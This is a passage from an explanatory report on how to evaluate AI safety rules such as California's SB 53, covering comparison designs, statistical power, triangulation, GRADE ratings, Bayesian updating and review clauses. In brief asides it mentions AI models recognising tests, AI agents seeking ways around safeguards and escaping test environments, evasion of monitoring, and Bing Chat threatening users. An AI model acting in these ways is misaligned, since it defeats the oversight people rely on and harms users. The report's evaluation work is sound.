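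When the effects of overlapping rules are hard to separate, evaluators can sometimes study the rules together instead. The UK guidance gives the example of several projects that aim to improve the same town. Each project is a confounder for the others, and the guidance suggests that the strongest evidence may come from evaluating them together. The same reasoning applies to a developer subject to SB 53, the EU rules and its own framework. An estimate of their joint effect would be more reliable than a guess at each rule's share, but it would be of little use to California in deciding whether to repeal SB 53 alone.

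Qualitative comparative analysis suits groups that are too small for statistics and too large for a detailed history of each case. It works best with 10 to 50 cases, so the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments would fit. The evaluator would record whether each company published a framework on time and whether it met a few conditions, such as being required by law to publish one or already having a safety team. The evaluator would then look for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with on-time publication. More than one combination may do so, since a company might publish because of a law or because of its safety team. But four yes-or-no conditions already produce 16 possible combinations, so many would have only one company or none.

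Occasionally no comparison is necessary. If a project supplies water to a village and people then spend less time fetching it, the project is obviously the cause. A few AI requirements might be as simple to evaluate, such as a duty to use a new official reporting form that nobody had any other reason to fill in. The UK government would let evaluators skip the comparison only where they are confident that nothing else would have changed, which is rarely true of developers' safety practices.

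### Starting with a feasibility study

The feasibility study that Lane recommends, also called an evaluability assessment, helps evaluators choose a design and refine the possible counterfactuals. For the outside-testing rule, they could spend a couple of months counting the developers and models, checking how far back repair records go, and asking companies what access they would allow.

They would also calculate the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. A study with low power will often miss a real effect, and its positive results are also less trustworthy. For example, researchers might study 100 standards, of which 20 work, using tests that give false positives for 5 percent of the other 80.

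| Power | Working standards detected | Useless standards that appear to work | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The UK government recommends higher statistical power where missing an effect would have serious consequences, such as when a policy is expensive or hard to reverse. Frontier AI fits this description, but evaluators cannot raise power by recruiting more developers. If the feasibility study shows that an impact study would have 20 percent power, they may do better to spend the money on checking compliance and tracing a few decisions in detail.

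A standard may also need improvement before anyone measures its impact. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) announces new guidance on "Test and Learn", in which officials try parts of a policy on a small scale and revise them before a full evaluation. For example, California could ask two developers to use a draft template for outside tests. The state could then rewrite whatever the testers found unclear. This would not show that outside testing makes models safer. An evaluator should also keep results from the draft separate from results for the final rule.

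### Triangulation

Triangulation means answering one question with several methods whose likely errors differ. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the outside-testing rule led developers to fix a larger number of serious faults before release. Repair logs might show an increase only because staff had begun to log small repairs separately. Engineers might exaggerate in interviews. A team that attacks old and new models would get misleading results if the new ones were better at recognising tests. If all three methods point to an improvement, none of these errors alone can explain all three results.

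Where the information comes from matters more than the number of methods. A company's repair logs, its published safety report and an interview with its head of safety are three sources, but a company that wants to look good can influence all of them.

It helps to include a measure that is likely to make the standard look worse than it is. If a rule requires reporting, for example, counts of recorded incidents tend to do this because more incidents get reported, while developers' own test results probably make the rule look better than it is. If recorded incidents fall despite fuller reporting, the change in reporting can't explain the fall. If the two measures disagree, the rule's actual effect is probably somewhere between them.

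### Rating a body of evidence

Health researchers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how much confidence all the studies of a question deserve together. They rate each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, such as comparisons of adopters with non-adopters, usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

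- risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in how researchers carried out the studies
- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, when the studies cover different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- imprecision, usually because the samples are small
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results are less likely to appear

They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large, if the effect grows with the amount of treatment, or if the likely confounders would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

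The closest evidence on whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces harm from AI comes from studies of OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard. Those studies are observational, so the rating starts at low. It should drop to very low because the American and Danish results differ, and injuries at work are very indirect evidence about AI failures. For the claim that evaluators would be more honest if developers did not choose and pay them, the rating starts at high because the claim draws on the randomised audit experiment in Gujarat. That experiment covered polluting plants in one Indian state, so it is also indirect evidence about AI, and a rating of moderate or low seems right.

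GRADE reviewers can raise the rating of evidence that shows a large effect, usually one that at least halves or doubles the risk, but they generally do so only if the studies have no serious weaknesses. Organisations certified under the Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 percent fewer insurance claims, which is a large enough effect, but selection effects probably account for part of this difference.

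A very low rating means that the true effect could easily differ a lot from the estimate, not that the standard is useless. Evidence about frontier developers will probably rate low as long as there are so few of them. An official who acted only on moderate or stronger evidence could rarely justify adding a rule for these companies or repealing an existing one.

Publication bias is easier to fix. Since April 2024, UK government departments have had to enter every evaluation in a public registry, so later reviewers can see which studies never reported their results. A similar registry for evaluations of AI standards would cost little, and now is a good time to start one because there are few evaluations to enter.

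### Combining findings with Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating turns several findings into a single probability by the same arithmetic as in process tracing, with one ratio for each finding.

For example, suppose a comparison of adopters with non-adopters has a 60 percent chance of showing an improvement if the standard works. Without bias, it might have a 5 percent chance of showing one if the standard does nothing, so an improvement would favour effectiveness by 12 to 1. If selection effects raise that 5 percent to 20, the ratio is only 3 to 1. A second finding, that adopters scored better on a rubric after adopting the standard, might favour effectiveness by 2 to 1.

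The formula for two findings is:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for the first finding × ratio for the second, given the first

Starting from even odds, two independent findings with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2 give odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent. But if the researchers behind both findings relied on the same company disclosures, and the companies had exaggerated, both findings would be wrong. The second finding then adds almost nothing to the first, so its ratio is close to 1 and the final odds are about 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If outsiders had verified some of the disclosures behind the second finding, its ratio might be 1.5, and the probability would be 82 percent.

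The starting odds that a standard works also matter. Rossi's "iron law" is that the expected effect of a large social programme is zero, which is a reason to start below even odds.

| Starting probability that the standard works | After two independent findings | After two findings from the same disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 86% | 75% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% |

The sceptic in the first row ends up thinking that the standard probably works if the findings are independent, but not otherwise. Independence makes very little difference to someone who began as a believer. An evaluator can publish the ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds.

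The UK government warns that the method needs a highly skilled facilitator. The findings must also all bear on the same claim. "The standard works" is too vague a claim, because one finding might be about better paperwork and another about fewer successful attacks.

### How a review of workplace safety combined 100 studies

In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) combined evidence from 100 studies of 120 safety measures, with very different designs. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, 30 compared two groups before and after a change, and 54 tracked injuries over a series of measurements. They found these studies by searching the literature up to July 2015, screening 42,927 references and reading 485 reports in full. They excluded another 94 studies that only compared a single group before and after a change.

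The researchers pooled numbers only where at least two studies had tested the same type of measure against a similar alternative, with similar outcomes and follow-up times. They also refused to pool studies if more than about 80 percent of the variation between results seemed to come from real differences and not chance. Only seven sets of studies qualified, among them studies of law enforcement and of engineering controls, such as guards on machines. They described the rest in words, including all 54 time series. To say how strong the evidence was for each type of measure, they used these rules:

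| Level of evidence | Studies required |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least three of high quality, with consistent findings |
| Moderate | Two of high quality, or three of medium and high quality, with consistent findings |
| Limited | One of high quality, or two of medium or high quality, with consistent findings |
| Mixed | Studies of medium and high quality whose findings conflict |
| Insufficient | One of medium quality, or only low-quality studies |

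Dyreborg and colleagues could rate a time series as high quality if it met eight of ten criteria, so three good ones could provide strong evidence. GRADE reviewers would normally give the same studies a starting rating of low. For evaluating laws, the approach of Dyreborg and colleagues seems more useful. They explain that a law usually affects everyone at the same moment, so a randomised trial is impossible, and that time series are the only evidence on some kinds of legislation. However, several time series may share a bias. For example, accident risks at work have been falling for about 30 years, so a new law can look effective if researchers do not allow for the trend.

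Their test of consistency is also lenient, because it only requires estimates to point in the same direction. By this rule, the American estimate that OHSAS 18001 cut injuries by 20 percent would count as consistent with the Danish estimate of about 1 percent for severe accidents.

The review found that engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches, especially when they did not depend on workers deciding to use them. Training and other attempts to change individual behaviour prevented fewer. Laws had modest effects, and enforcement had smaller but more consistent ones. The evidence was limited or insufficient for audits and certification, which most resemble current AI standards.

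A modest effect can prevent a lot of harm if a law covers enough people. Suppose 3 percent of workers have an accident each year. A law that prevents 5 percent of accidents among a million workers would prevent 1,500 accidents a year, while a machine guard that prevents half of the accidents among 10,000 workers would prevent 150.

The engineering result suggests that a test environment with no internet connection may prevent more escapes than a rule telling staff to watch the AI agents. This is only a hypothesis because AI agents, unlike saws, can look for ways around their safeguards, and they have found ways out of test environments.

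AI evaluators cannot yet do a review like this because there are hardly any studies to combine, but they can make a later one easier. If California, New York and Illinois agreed on one definition of an escape and one measure of agents' working hours, researchers could eventually pool results from all three states' laws.

### What to do when the evidence conflicts

The UK government advises evaluators to examine conflicting findings, consider possible explanations and look for more evidence. Before averaging the findings, evaluators should check whether they concern the same link in the theory of change, the same population and the same version of the standard.

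Many conflicts disappear at this stage. For example, an evaluation might find that 95 percent of new models underwent outside testing, that attacks succeeded no less often than before, and that reported incidents rose. The first finding concerns compliance, the second risk, and the third a mixture of harm and reporting. All three can be true, and together they suggest that developers are obeying the rule without becoming safer. An overall score of "partly effective" would hide this. The laboratory and computer-based trials of AI help for biology novices probably conflicted for a similar reason.

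The same applies to differences in population. If outside testing helps small developers a great deal and large ones hardly at all, the average describes neither group, and a legislature might want to apply the rule only to small developers. The version of the rule also matters, because standards change. Suppose attack success fell by 12 points under the original rule and by 2 points after the state loosened its definition of an outside evaluator. The average is 7 points, which is not the effect of either version. Comparing the two results is more useful, because it shows that the looser definition may have reduced the rule's effect by 10 points.

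If the link, population and version all match, the evaluator can ask whether chance explains the gap. Imagine that one study estimates a fall of 8 points with a margin of error of 4, and another a fall of 2 points with a margin of 8. The estimates differ by 6 points, and the margin of error for this difference is:

√(4² + 8²) = 8.9

The gap could easily be chance, so averaging is reasonable. The usual method weights each study by one over its squared margin, which here gives the more precise study four times the weight of the other:

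(4 × 8 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 6.8

The combined estimate is a fall of 6.8 points, with a margin of about 3.6. It is more precise than either study's estimate if the two studies did not share data or a bias.

When two methods' results differ by more than chance can explain, one of the methods is probably biased, and averaging would mix the good result with the bad one. The evaluator should work out which error is more likely and what evidence would reveal it. For example, if a company's public report describes complete monitoring but an inside assessor has evaded it, the assessor's finding should count for more because the assessor tested the monitoring directly. If the cause of the difference stays unclear, it is better to publish both results than a compromise between them.

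### How much proof to require before acting

Even a careful synthesis can leave a legislature unsure whether a rule works, with an estimated probability of, say, 43 percent. People disagree about whether governments should act on evidence this uncertain.

Advocates of evidence-based AI policy argue that rules should follow from scientific understanding, not hype, and that regulators should consider marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to that already posed by existing tools such as search engines. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The argument has some force because rules cost money, and companies that spend it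 on a useless safeguard cannot spend it on a better one. Many supporters of this view also want governments to produce more evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence before regulating can block rules that would supply that evidence. It also argues that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for the industry or taken its money. A harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had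 carried a one in ten risk of disaster, there would still have been a 39 percent chance of nine safe flights in a row.

Some evidence may never exist unless a law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice will have little documentation to show an evaluator.

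Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

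Critics might object that such rules are burdensome or will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised much of this work. They add that if lawmakers later adopt stricter rules because of the information, that is how evidence-based policy should work.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since the seventeen researchers demanded strong evidence only for policies with heavy commitments. But the distinction between process rules and substantive rules is less clear than Casper and colleagues suggest. A rule requiring developers to commission an outside test is a process rule, yet it could delay releases for months if only two evaluators are qualified. Process rules can also fail to produce evidence. For example, few employers published audits under New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms.

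A simple calculation shows why the same evidence can justify one rule and not another. A legislature that wants the best expected result should adopt a rule if the probability that it works is higher than:

loss if it fails / (loss if it fails + gain if it works)

If outside testing wastes $24 million when it fails and brings a net gain of $240 million when it works, the threshold is 24/264, or 9 percent. A rule that delayed every release by six months might waste $3 billion if it failed and gain $3 billion if it worked, so its threshold would be 50 percent. The sceptic who put the chance of success at 43 percent should support outside testing and oppose the delay. People may disagree about how much proof to require because they estimate the gain differently, especially if it includes preventing a catastrophe.

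### Gathering evidence through the law itself

The calculation treats a failed rule as a one-off loss, but a bad rule can be hard to remove. Companies hire staff to comply with it, and auditors build businesses on it, so both may resist a change. The rule may also prescribe tests designed for older models. Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment write that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

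They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. Under an approach they call "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. This commits the state to fewer details that might turn out to be wrong. Singer and colleagues expect the results to depend for years on early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. They do not think policy should stop at SB 53.

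The approach is better for learning about AI risks than for testing whether SB 53 reduces them, because the law took effect for every covered developer at once and the public will see only anonymized incident totals. California could cheaply make the law's effect easier to measure by choosing at random which companies' claims it checks first, collecting usage data for each model, and giving approved researchers access to individual incident reports.

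### Review clauses

A law can also require its own evaluation. A duty-to-review clause requires the government to assess the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force. A sunset clause makes the law expire on a certain date unless the legislature renews it. The UK government requires evaluation of regulations that contain either clause.

The choice between a duty to review and a sunset clause matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, which is the most likely result for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If a review put the effect of the outside-testing rule at 7 points, with a margin of 6, the rule would stay in force under a duty to review but expire under a sunset clause unless its supporters won another vote. A duty to review therefore suits cheap rules that produce information. A sunset clause better suits an expensive restriction adopted by a legislature on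 weak evidence, although it gives companies a reason to wait the rule out instead of investing in compliance.

To produce a useful review, the clause should not only set a date but also name an independent evaluator, fund the review, and give the evaluator a legal right to the necessary data, starting with a baseline from before the rule takes effect. For the outside-testing rule, a review after one year could cover compliance and the supply of evaluators, and one after three years could estimate the effect on attacks.

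The legislature could also decide in advance what to do about each possible result. The requirement might lapse if the entire margin of error around the estimated effect were below 10 points, and extend to smaller developers if it were entirely above. If the result was unclear, the rule could continue for another two years while the state collected the data the first review had lacked. People who disagree about whether outside testing works may still agree on terms like these, because each side expects the evidence to favour it.
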